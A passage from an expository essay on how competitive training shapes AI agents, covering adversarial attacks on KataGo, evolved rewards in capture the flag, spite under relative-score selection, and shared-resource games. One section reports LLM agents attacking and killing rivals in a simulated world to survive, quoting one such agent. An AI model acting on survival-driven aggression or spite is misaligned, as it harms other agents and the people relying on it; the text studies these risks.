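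*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo. A new cyclic adversary won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 4,096 continuations per move. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, adds that it won 27 per cent at 65,536 continuations. KataGo's developers also trained it on positions from this attack, but the next adversary won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 continuations. Another adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. It induced KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it from recapturing.

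The researchers then spent nine rounds training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. When it could look ahead, each version of KataGo won over 95 per cent of games against the adversary it had trained against. Yet the ninth and last adversary won 42 per cent of games against the final KataGo, even when KataGo examined 65,536 continuations. A separate adversary, not trained against the intermediate versions, won 81 per cent when KataGo examined 512 continuations. Its training took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defended KataGo. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 continuations, so the defence made attacks harder.

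This procedure resembles a small league with one main agent and one main exploiter, except that each adversary continued from the last, whereas AlphaStar's main exploiters kept starting afresh. All the adversaries in the series used some kind of ring, possibly because of this continuity, although the separate adversary also arrived at a ring after starting from an earlier attack that did not use one. Tseng and colleagues suggest that methods that maintain a varied population of strategies might do better, and that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the weakness. The computing power required is an obstacle, because finding attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them.

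In these experiments, each defence looked successful when the researchers tested it against the attacks it had trained on, but failed when they trained a new attacker. Similarly, a competitively trained agent's good behaviour towards familiar opponents is weak evidence of how it will behave towards one that is searching for a way to make it fail.

### What causes the weakness, and where things stand

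One possible cause was KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods and might fail to track a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. A cyclic adversary still won 78 per cent of games against it. This apparently rules out the network type, so they name self-play as a likely remaining cause, since an agent that only plays an opponent that evaluates positions the same way it does may never explore beyond that way of evaluating them.

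Self-play cannot be the only source of the weakness to cyclic attacks in Go, because networks trained without it are also vulnerable. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested two networks that had learned only by imitating a million human games. On 24 recorded games by the original cyclic adversary, the attack succeeded 70 per cent of the time against a convolutional network and 24 per cent against one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. A simpler explanation, which fits both human-trained and self-play networks, is that they saw too few rings in training. The mixed network's improvement may not last against a new attacker, because Ju and colleagues did not train an adversary against it.

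*When Actions Disappear (2026)* trained adversaries to remove some of a self-play agent's available actions in poker and other small games. In the largest poker game tested, targeted removals did 4.8 times as much damage as random ones, up from 2.2 times in a much smaller version. The agents did not recover with further training. A Go adversary cannot remove its opponent's actions in this way, so these results concern a different weakness, but they again show that an agent's success in its usual game depends on conditions that training never varied.

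In July 2026, KataGo's public training site announced the first official release to support transformer networks, and in August the project began switching its self-play to them. These networks are stronger than all of KataGo's earlier models. However, their ratings come only from games between KataGo networks and may be slightly inflated as a result, according to the site. Such games could not have revealed the cyclic attack in 2022 and cannot show whether a newly trained adversary would beat the transformers.

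## How selection for winning rewrites internal rewards in capture the flag

In the StarCraft league, DeepMind varied the opponents an agent met but fixed the reward for winning in advance. In an earlier project, in which agents played capture the flag, DeepMind let selection change the rewards too. Each agent had an internal reward, a set of weights on game events, and these weights changed during training according to which ones produced winners. Animals' drives, such as hunger and thirst, plausibly arose in a similar way, so the experiment is the closest laboratory case to the evolutionary history that leads people to expect self-play to produce competitive agents.

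### The game and its thirteen events

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play capture the flag in teams of two in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. A player scores by taking the flag from the opponents' base and bringing it home while their own team's flag is at its base. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and returns to their base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each agent saw only the pixels of its own first-person view, and the map changed from game to game.

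An agent takes 4,500 actions in a game, and the result comes only at the end. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0.99, which halves a reward's value for every 69 steps of delay, or less than five seconds of play. Actions in the first four minutes therefore get almost no credit for a win, and agents that trained by self-play on wins and losses alone learned nothing. In one-against-one Dota 2, however, OpenAI (2018) trained an agent to the level of semi-professional players on wins and losses alone, although it learned about ten times more slowly than with more frequent rewards.

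Jaderberg and colleagues used 13 game events to give their agents more frequent rewards. The table shows whether each event counted for or against the agent and, in brackets, the points Quake's own scoring system awards for it.

| Event | By the agent | By its teammate | By an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing the flag | + (6) | + (5) | − (0) |
| Picking up the flag | + (1) | + (0) | − (0) |
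| Returning a dropped flag to base | + (1) | + (0) | − (0) |
| Tagging a player who has the flag | + (2) | no event | − (0), if the agent is the one tagged |
| Tagging a player without the flag | + (1) | no event | − (0), if the agent is the one tagged |

The internal reward covered all 13 events. Quake's system leaves out seven of them, including everything the opponents do. The researchers chose the sign of each weight, and the weights started at random sizes between 0.1 and 10.

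### Two loops

The inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning. If ρₜ stands for what happens in the game at step t, and w(ρₜ) is the agent's weight for that event, the policy learns to maximise

J(inner) = E[Σ γᵗ w(ρₜ)]

The outer loop adjusts the weights w, along with training settings φ such as the learning rate, to maximise

J(outer) = P(the agent's team wins), for a policy trained with w and φ

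Under the first formula, the policy learns to collect whatever its weights reward, such as flags or tags, whether or not that helps it win. The second formula measures only winning, so the weights survive if policies trained on them win.

The outer loop is a form of population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and replaces weaker ones with altered copies of stronger ones. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) had used the method to tune settings such as learning rates during training. The capture-the-flag project extended the method to tune the reward as well.

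DeepMind trained 30 agents at once, each for about 450,000 games. For every game, the program picked one agent at random and then three more that were likely to be close to it in skill. It split the four into teams at random, so two agents could be partners in one game and opponents in the next.

To see how a replacement works, suppose agent A has an Elo rating of 1,300 and agent B has 1,200. From time to time, the program compares B with another agent, in this case A, and estimates how often two copies of A would beat two copies of B. It treats a team's rating as the sum of its players' ratings, so the gap of 100 points becomes 200:

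P(A's team wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)) ≈ 0.76

The threshold is 70 per cent, so the program overwrites B with A's neural network, reward weights and training settings. It then gives each inherited value a 5 per cent chance of changing by 20 per cent, up or down. A penalty of 1.0 for an opponent's capture usually stays at 1.0 but may become 0.8 or 1.2. If the 13 weights change independently, about half of all copies differ from their parent in at least one of them. The new B then plays 1,000 games before its values can change again. If training with the altered weights produces a better policy, B's rating rises and other agents copy it. If the policy is worse, the program eventually overwrites B again.

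The 2018 preprint says that an agent copies the better one if its own chance of winning is "less than 70%". Taken literally, this would make an agent with a 60 per cent chance copy a weaker rival. The example above instead assumes that the stronger agent needs at least a 70 per cent chance, which corresponds to a gap of about 74 rating points. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), a survey, also gives 70 per cent and says that the losing agent does the copying. The exact figure is a design choice, and *Sample Factory* (2020), a later system that also altered reward weights, replaced an agent only when its win rate fell below half that of the best agent.

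### What the rewards became

Jaderberg and colleagues plot three of the 13 weights during training. The weight on picking up the opponents' flag was high early on and later fell. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for when opponents capture the flag both doubled. Each change is at most 20 per cent, so a weight needs about four increases in the same line of descent to double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

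The first change may happen because a beginner has to learn to reach the flag before other skills matter. Once every agent in the population can reach it, a large reward for doing so no longer separates winners from losers. It could even do harm by encouraging agents to keep grabbing the flag without bringing it home. Stopping opponents becomes more valuable as they get better at scoring. It also helps the agent's own team score, because a team cannot capture a flag while its own is missing.

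The agents' behaviour changed over the same period. The researchers used a program to sort two-second stretches of play into 32 types. Waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear was common early in training. Following a teammate became very common midway and then mostly disappeared. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's post about the work, explains that the agents had learned to cooperate in a more complementary way. Two players who travel together leave their base empty, so a pair that divides attack and defence has an advantage. Defending the home base became more frequent again towards the end, which Jaderberg and colleagues connect with the larger penalty for opponents' captures.

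The evidence linking the reward weights to the behaviour is mostly their timing. No comparison run kept the early weights to the end to test whether the agents would have started defending anyway. A successful agent's weights are also copied together with its neural network, so a useless weight can take over the population because the agent carrying it plays well for other reasons. Biologists call this hitchhiking when it happens to genes. It could easily have influenced the result in a population of only 30 agents, and Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping the population diverse as a limitation.

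One comparison suggests that the internal rewards helped. The researchers used the same population method to train a simpler version of the agent twice, once on Quake's points and once on evolved weights. They had pairs of agents play "fetch", which is capture the flag with no opponents. The agents trained on Quake's points scored 14 flags per match, and those with evolved weights scored 23. But the evolved reward also covered the seven events that earn no points in Quake, so some of the gain may have come from rewarding more events rather than from selection.

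### Playing with and against people

In DeepMind's tournament, 40 people with experience of first-person games played in random teams with one another and with the agents. They did not know which players were agents, and they could not talk to each other. On maps that neither side had seen, teams of two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. People beat a pair of agents only when partnered with an agent, and then in 5 per cent of games.

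Quick reactions explain part of the agents' advantage over people. The agents took 258 milliseconds on average to try to tag a newly visible opponent, compared with 559 for people. They hit with 80 per cent of their attempts, while people hit with 48 per cent. When DeepMind trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, strong human players still won only 21 per cent of their games against them.

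Two professional games testers, who could talk to each other, had more success. After six hours of practice on a single complex map, they could win consistently. They studied the routes the agents preferred, drew maps of them, and timed their captures to avoid the agents. The agents had stopped learning by then, so they kept taking the same routes however often they lost. Their training had not prepared them for opponents who could study them for hours on one map. It had prepared them for new maps, and when the map changed every game, the testers found no reliable method. They won only 25 per cent of those games and drew another 6.3 per cent.

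In a survey, the tournament's participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. DeepMind's post gives no scores, and the agents' skill may have improved the survey results, since people tend to like a partner who keeps capturing flags. The agents had never played with a person before. One reason they could do so successfully is that their partners changed from game to game during training, so an agent that could win only with a copy of itself would have had a low performance rating. Agents trained in other games do not always cooperate this well with unfamiliar people.

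Selection for winning thus increased the rewards for opposing rivals, while the same agents became good partners. Both follow from a contest between teams.

### Where rewards come from

Nine years earlier, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had set out the theory behind such an experiment. Reinforcement learning usually takes the reward as given. In an animal, evolution supplied it, so Singh and colleagues ask which reward function evolution would favour. They separate three things:

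- fitness, a score for the agent's whole life
- the reward function, which is fixed at birth and drives learning
- the values an agent learns during its life, which predict future reward in its particular surroundings

The optimal reward function is the r that maximizes expected fitness, E[F(h)], across the environments an agent might be born into. Here h is the history of an agent that learns from r, and F(h) is the fitness of that history.

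The optimal reward need not resemble fitness. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by one for every step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.01 for being hungry and −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, so it penalised thirst by 0.04. Every function that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst, but agents that found relief from thirst too rewarding had lower fitness.

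Tagging an opponent in capture the flag is like drinking in this simulation. It doesn't add to the final score, but it helps an agent score. In both cases, selection for one quantity produced a reward for another. This supports the first half of the argument for an evolved competitor, that selection for beating rivals can produce a reward for acting against them.

The most important limit to the likeness is that DeepMind supplied the list of possible drives. The agents could not acquire a reward for anything outside the 13 events. They also could not turn a reward into a penalty or a penalty into a reward, because raising or lowering a number by 20 per cent never changes its sign. The researchers had decided before training that tagging opponents was good and that opponents' captures were bad. Selection only changed how much each event counted, so the experiment cannot show whether competition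 would create a drive to dominate that was not already on the list.

Inheritance also works differently. Animals, like the agents on the grid, inherit a reward system but have to learn most of their skills from scratch. A copied capture-the-flag agent inherits its parent's fully trained network along with the reward weights. A reward weight can therefore spread without ever having to train a new agent successfully, which makes hitchhiking easier.

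Both processes judge an agent relative to others. Selecting on relative scores can favour spite in some games, but in capture the flag, an agent that sabotaged its teammate would lose along with it.

### A reward is not yet a goal

During training, the internal reward's weights determine which actions become more probable. After training, they no longer change the network, which chooses actions from what it sees and remembers. A finished agent may defend its base because it has something like the aim of preventing captures, or because it has just learned what to do when an opponent comes through the door. The same weights could have trained either, so the internal reward alone doesn't show that agents have goals, although DeepMind's post says it lets them "generate their own internal goals, such as capturing a flag".

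The separation is not quite complete in these agents, because the network receives its previous reward as one of its inputs. A policy can use this input to detect events such as a teammate's capture of a flag out of sight, without trying to increase the reward itself. Researchers could test whether a trained agent pursues the reward by turning the penalty for opponents' captures into a bonus and letting the agent play without further training. An agent that pursued the reward should start to let its opponents score. If it kept defending, the reward was at most a source of information. However, an agent might also let opponents score simply because the unfamiliar input disrupted its play.

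The network also learned to predict its future internal reward. Singh and colleagues write that learned values give direction to an agent's preferred behaviour, and their own agents usually take the action with the highest predicted value. The predictions affect the capture-the-flag agents' behaviour less directly. A separate part of the network chooses the actions, and training uses the predictions to measure whether an action turned out better than expected.

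It would also be hard to say which reward the finished policy had adopted, because its network descends from agents that trained on a high reward weight for picking up the flag and then on a series of other weights. Habits learned under the earlier rewards could persist alongside later ones.

The fetch game comes close to the test for a lasting disposition, because it moves agents to a world without rivals. The full capture-the-flag agents scored 37 flags per match there, compared with 44 for agents of the same design that had trained only on fetching, so they did not spend most of the match guarding a base that nobody was attacking. Some needless defence might contribute to the seven-flag gap, but less practice at fetching might equally explain it, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

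The comparison with animals would be much closer if an agent kept learning from its internal reward after deployment. An animal's reward system keeps shaping new habits in new surroundings throughout its life. An evolved reward for tagging opponents could do the same in an agent that kept learning, whether or not its policy held any goal at the start. DeepMind's trained agents did not learn during their matches with the testers, so the experiment provides no evidence about this case.

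### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

OpenAI's designers set by hand what DeepMind had partly left to selection. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five players each control a character called a hero. It learned from self-play, with 80 per cent of games against its current self and 20 per cent against past versions. Each hero earned rewards for things that human players also track, such as wealth, kills and deaths. A setting called team spirit determined how far the heroes shared these rewards. If τ is the team spirit, rᵢ is hero i's own reward and r̄ is the team's average, the hero trains on

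(1 − τ) rᵢ + τ r̄

Suppose one hero earns 10 points for a kill and its four teammates earn nothing, so the average is 2. With τ = 0, the killer keeps all 10. With τ = 0.3, it gets 7.6 and each teammate gets 0.6. With τ = 0.8, it gets 3.6 and each teammate gets 1.6. With τ = 1, all five get 2, and no hero has any reason to take a kill from another.

OpenAI raised the setting from 0 to 1 during training. A low value makes basic skills easier to learn because each hero's reward then depends mainly on its own actions. When OpenAI later trained a new version from scratch, it started at 0.3, moved to 0.8, and planned to end at 1. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the new version matched the original's skill before reaching that last step, so playing at that level did not require full sharing.

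The designers also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's, which stopped the two teams from finding situations in which both could collect rewards. OpenAI Five's heroes cooperated with teammates and competed against opponents because two lines in the reward calculation gave them more reward for doing so.

The weight that a capture-the-flag agent put on a teammate's capture, compared with its own, was a rough equivalent of team spirit. Quake's points give 5 for a teammate's capture and 6 for the agent's own. Selection could widen or narrow that gap, but none of the three weights that Jaderberg and colleagues plot concerns a teammate, so their results do not show whether winning favoured more or less sharing.

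After playing against OpenAI Five, the Dota commentator Blitz said that it felt like "five selfless players". The description fits its play, since OpenAI Five gave its supporting heroes, who usually get resources last, plenty of gold and experience early in the game. But the heroes were selfless only toward teammates whose rewards OpenAI had included in the average, and the company could have trained more selfish heroes by giving that average less weight.

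## When harming or depriving rivals pays

When OpenAI trained agents to play Dota 2, it subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's, so lowering the opponents' reward raised the hero's. Selection can have the same effect without this subtraction if a training program keeps or copies the agents that score higher than others, and agents can affect one another's scores. An agent can then get ahead by lowering a rival's score as well as by raising its own.

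Agents can also harm rivals because removing a rival leaves more food. This can happen under any kind of reward, but only selection on relative scores favors harm that brings the agent no other benefit.

### Why relative scores reward harm

In evolutionary game theory, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once a whole population uses it, a newcomer with a different strategy cannot do better than the rest. The standard theory assumes an infinite population, in which one newcomer does not affect the others' average payoff. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the idea to finite populations, where a newcomer can also do better than the rest by making them do worse.

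Let πᵢ be the newcomer's payoff and π̄ the average payoff of the other N − 1 agents. The newcomer's strategy spreads if πᵢ is greater than π̄, so selection favours whatever raises the difference

πᵢ − π̄

In *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict*, Konrad and Morath (2011) call a strategy stable if, when everyone else uses it, no other strategy makes this difference larger.

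Now suppose an act costs its author c points and costs one of the N − 1 rivals d points. The author's payoff falls by c, and the rivals' average falls by d/(N − 1). The difference therefore changes by

−c + d/(N − 1)

which is positive when d > (N − 1)c. With two agents, harm pays whenever it costs the victim more than it costs the author. With 30 agents, the size of DeepMind's capture-the-flag population, the damage must be more than 29 times the cost. This fits Schaffer's finding that such behaviour becomes stronger as the population shrinks.

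N is the number of agents whose scores the program compares, which can be smaller than the number it trains. If a program trains 30 agents but decides which to copy by comparing the scores of two that have just played each other, N is 2. The threshold also assumes a single victim. An act that lowers every rival's score by d, such as spoiling a resource they all depend on, lowers their average by d too, so it raises the agent's score relative to theirs whenever d > c, however large the population.

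If training instead rewards each agent's absolute score, the act lowers the agent's own reward by c, and the damage to the rival doesn't affect that reward. The act benefits the agent overall only if it also brings a gain greater than c, such as food the rival would have eaten.

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, give an example of how much the two kinds of selection can differ. Two players each choose A or B:

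| | Opponent chooses A | Opponent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | Player 4, opponent 4 | Player 1, opponent 2 |
| Player chooses B | Player 2, opponent 1 | Player 0, opponent 0 |

Playing A earns more than playing B whatever the opponent does, so two agents that learn from their own scores should both settle on A and get 4 each. But if one agent switches to B while the other keeps playing A, its own score falls to 2 and its opponent's falls to 1. If the program keeps whichever of the two scores higher, B takes over and both agents score 0. A larger population reverses the result. If four agents all play one another, a lone A-player among three B-players scores 3 in total while each B-player scores 2, so A spreads.

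Duersch and colleagues also point out that any symmetric two-player game becomes zero-sum if each player's payoff is replaced by that payoff minus the opponent's. Selecting agents on relative scores can therefore make a mixed-motive game zero-sum, although it changes nothing in chess or Go, which are zero-sum already.

Relative scores also make agents fight harder. In Konrad and Morath's model, two teams of n players compete for a prize worth Q to each member of the winning team. Each player chooses an effort level, and a team's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Players who maximise their own payoff spend Q/(4n) each, while the evolutionarily stable effort is Q/(4n − 2). In a duel (n = 1), the stable effort is half the prize instead of a quarter, so the two players together spend as much as the prize is worth. With teams of five, the stable effort is only about 11 per cent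 higher than the payoff-maximising effort.

### From harmful acts to spite

An agent that harms rivals whenever it benefits from doing so may be selfish rather than spiteful. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, find the same threshold for animals and call the behaviour selfish. In a small population, an animal that harms its competitors leaves more room for its own offspring. Their example is an animal that keeps others out by holding more territory than it needs. The predicted territory size is 1/(aN), where N is the population size and a measures how much each extra unit of territory reduces the animal's fertility, so halving the population doubles the territory. Biologists call behaviour spiteful only if it lowers the reproductive success of both the actor and the victim. Patel and colleagues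 show that spite can evolve only if animals direct the harm at those less related to them than the rest.

By that standard, an agent that sabotages a rival and so keeps its place in the training population is selfish. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, instead define spite by motive. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to stop other agents from getting what they want. A harmful act that raises an agent's rank might come from that motive or only from a learned rule about which moves win.

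Selection may reveal little about motive. In a second version of Konrad and Morath's model, selection acts on how much players care about the payoffs of teammates and opponents, and the players then choose their own effort. Many combinations of altruism towards teammates and spite towards opponents are stable, because more of one can make up for less of the other. All of these combinations lead to the same effort, so selection in this model determines how hard the players fight but not how much of each motive they have.

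Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could nevertheless produce spite:

- **Commitment.** If others believe that an agent will accept heavy losses to hurt them, they may give in to its demands. Spite could then spread because of the concessions it brings.
- **A direct proxy for reward.** If training keeps the agent with the highest score, harming the others is a direct way to succeed, and the agent may come to value the harm itself.
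- **Imitation of people.** Humans often retaliate when it gains them nothing. A model that learns from their behaviour or preferences could pick up the same tendency.
- **Faulty generalisation.** An agent might learn to threaten endless punishment for any breach of cooperation. If the threat works, no one breaches and the punishment never happens in training, so nothing selects against its being far too harsh.

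The second of these is the most relevant to competitive self-play, because it follows from the scoring rule alone. The commitment route also requires others to recognise that an agent is spiteful. Imitation does not require competition and could affect any model that starts from human data.

Ngo's essay is a theoretical argument, not an experiment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when AI systems interact, also considers it plausible that competitive training could give AI systems some of the worse human traits, such as vengefulness and spite towards outsiders. This might happen because developers select on relative performance, or because the agents' goals conflict, as when several must control the same limited resource. But the survey lists two questions as largely unanswered: whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone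 to conflict than those rewarded for absolute performance, and whether any such effect persists outside the training tasks. The calculation above can't answer either question, because it shows only which acts a relative score rewards.

### Selecting on absolute performance

Macé and colleagues propose, as one remedy, selecting agents on absolute performance. The same problem arises in tournaments where researchers submit programs to play games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines a tournament in which players occasionally get a chance to secretly remove 100 points from an opponent's score without losing any themselves. A player who cares only about points has no reason to do this, but one who cares about rank always will, and would even give up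 a few points to do it, because the opponent might drop below them in the table.

Oesterheld expects the incentive to harm rivals to matter little in simple prisoner's dilemmas, where players have few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much themselves, but to matter more in complex games. A large field also weakens the incentive, since a random opponent is then unlikely to be a close rival. It does so less if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other, because their games are then effectively zero-sum.

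Paying entrants in proportion to their points would remove the incentive to hurt opponents, but Oesterheld considers it impractical because it would pay people merely for entering, and prestige would still go to the winner. Organizers could instead divide the entrants into two groups, have each program play only against the other group, and rank it only within its own. No one would then gain rank by hurting an opponent. But each program would meet about half as many opponents, so its score would be a less reliable measure of how good it is.

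AI training doesn't involve prize money or prestige, but selecting on absolute performance is still difficult. A program with room for a fixed number of agents needs a rule for which ones to keep. If it compares the points of agents that have played one another, it is selecting on relative scores, even though each agent's points are an absolute number. It could instead keep every agent that reaches a fixed score, but once all the agents reach that threshold, it no longer separates good agents from better ones. Oesterheld's two groups would avoid both problems, provided the program copied agents only within a group. Alternatively, each agent can learn from its own reward without any copying, as in many of the experiments on shared resources.

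None of this helps in a two-player zero-sum game. Macé and colleagues suggest replacing such games with tasks that teach the same skills without rewarding harm, though developers would want evidence that the resulting agents were just as capable. The researchers also mention giving agents some reward for benefiting others.

People may want agents to punish cheats, so a test for spite has to distinguish it from useful deterrence. An agent known to be less spiteful might also get worse offers from rivals. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals often won't know what determines an agent's preferences. If they are right, the same ignorance makes spite less likely to evolve as a commitment device.

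### Gathering and Wolfpack

An agent trained only on its own score can still gain by harming a rival, if the rival would otherwise take something the agent could use. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied this in two simple grid games where each agent learned separately from its own reward.

In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, and a collected apple grows back after a fixed delay. Players can also fire a beam that removes the other player from the game for a set time after two hits, but neither player gains or loses points for this. Researchers varied the regrowth delay and the length of the time-out, trained agents for 40 million steps under each combination, and measured how often the agents fired while both were in play.

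Agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. Both conditions make the rival's absence more valuable. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, a rival did not reduce how many the agent could eat, and even agents that gave great weight to future rewards did not learn to attack. The differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate did change later, it almost always rose.

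Leibo and colleagues then matched aggressive agents, trained under scarcity, with peaceful ones trained on plentiful food. When the payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. An aggressive agent could remove a peaceful one and take all the apples. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each got some time alone with the food, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one got none. An agent therefore had reason to attack whether its opponent was peaceful or aggressive.

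In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance earns a reward, and each earns more if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when this bonus or the distance was larger. Some pairs met before hunting, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that larger networks made the harder behaviour in each game easier to learn. Hitting a moving rival in Gathering takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting together in Wolfpack takes more skill than hunting alone. This is evidence against the idea that more capable agents will generally be more aggressive, at least among agents this simple, whose standard networks had two layers of 32 units.

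Hits earned no points, so the results show agents removing rivals to get apples, but not that any agent valued the removal itself. The researchers came close to testing for that when they matched aggressive agents with peaceful ones at different levels of abundance, because agents trained under scarcity sometimes played where food was plentiful. But they analyzed payoffs, not how often those agents still fired when there was enough for everyone.

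### Depleting and guarding a shared stock

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) tests policies written by language models on a version of Gathering in which apples return after 25 steps, and notes that aggression wastes time and lowers the players' total. Apples grow back however few are left, so removing a player only reduces the number picked. If players can exhaust the food supply, aggression can raise their total instead.

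Perolat, Beattie and colleagues built such a game for 12 agents in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). An apple grows back faster when more apples remain within two squares of it. The chance per step is 10 per cent with more than four nearby and 1 per cent with one or two. With none, the apple doesn't return until the next episode. Agents can again fire a beam, which removes anyone it hits for 25 steps and earns no points.

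An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest without exhausting its apples. The group of 12 went through three phases:

1. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents became better at finding apples, and the supply remained healthy. They saw no benefit from the beam and mostly stopped using it.
2. Between about episodes 900 and 1,500, they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map. At the worst point, all the apples were gone about halfway through an episode, and the agents collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random.
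3. After that, agents learned to remove rivals when apples were scarce, and later when they were more plentiful too. The total harvest recovered and slightly passed its original level.

The harvest recovered because agents that were out of the game could not eat, which gave the apples time to grow back. In a comparison run without the beam, the agents often exhausted the supply before the episode ended. The fighting therefore benefited the group, though no agent was rewarded for conserving apples.

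Individual agents still had reason to fight more than was best for the group. After 3,000 episodes, agents that used the beam collected more than agents that did not, no matter how many others used it. But the average harvest was highest when seven of the agents did not use it.

In another experiment, only one of the 12 agents could fire. It learned to stay in a small part of the map and drive the others out. It kept the apples there healthy and collected more than the others, who exhausted most of the remaining map. When all the agents could fire, inequality depended on the map's walls. On maps divided into regions with a single entrance each, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive, but never did if one region was richer. Learning first gave no lasting advantage on maps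 that had no walls or several entrances to each region.

These experiments show that agents trained on their own harvest can learn to exclude others, and that the layout of a map affects how much they gain by doing so. The guarding agent behaves much like an animal defending a territory, but the experiments can't show whether it valued territory for its own sake. Guarding saved apples for it to eat later, which is a simpler explanation of its behavior.

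### Language models in a survival game

Language models can be tested in a survival game they never trained in, so their behaviour there can reveal tendencies they already had. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed eight models in a simulated world of 30 by 30 squares. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and dies when it has none left. It can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or attack another agent, killing it and taking its energy. The instructions described the world and the possible actions but did not include survival as a goal.

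In the harshest test, the researchers put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and none to collect. An agent that stayed still would last 20 steps, and one that killed its neighbour could last up to about twice as long. They also ran the test with instructions describing the situation as a game. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model attacked or shared.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, "game" version | Shared, "game" version |
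|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One agent told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." But five of the eight models never attacked in this test. The reported percentages and their spread are consistent with only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o's fall from 83.3 to 16.7 per cent was a fall from five attacks to one. The sample is too small for precise comparisons between models, and all eight are now well behind the strongest systems.

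Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on large amounts of text gives models "survival-oriented heuristics". They also told agents to fetch a treasure, sometimes by a path through deadly poison. GPT-4o always obeyed when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when it was poisoned. A single survival drive doesn't seem to explain both the attacks and the avoidance of poison, because the models that attacked were not always the ones that avoided it. GPT-4o did both, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials and still always obeyed the order to cross the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually shared its energy, but crossed the poison only a third of the time. The models seem to have responded to each situation differently, and for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, calling the situation a game was enough to change the response.

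The agents' stated reasons suggest that they took energy to stay alive, though a model's explanation may not reflect what caused its choice. Their behaviour in easier conditions also suggests this. In a larger simulation with energy to collect and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often and attacked only occasionally. Something the models had acquired before they competed in this world affected how they treated rivals. Human writing contains many stories of people who kill to survive and of people who share their last food, and the models' later training as assistants may have favoured some of these responses over others. To measure what competition adds, researchers would have to give one model the same test before and after self-play.

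## Hidden information, bluffing and false signals

In Gathering, an agent gained apples by removing its rival. If agents hold private information, they can also gain by influencing what a rival expects. In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, so a move can set a trap but can't misrepresent the position. In poker, Stratego or a negotiation, each side knows something the other doesn't, and its actions reveal some of it. When the players' interests conflict, information that helps one usually hurts the other, so training rewards actions that reveal little or that mislead.

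### Why the best poker strategy includes bluffs

Suppose two poker players have one round of betting left and the pot holds P = 1. One player, the bettor, is equally likely to have a hand that is certain to win or one that is certain to lose, and only the bettor knows which. The bettor can bet B = 1 or bet nothing. After a bet, the other player, the caller, can fold and give up the pot, or match the bet and compare hands.

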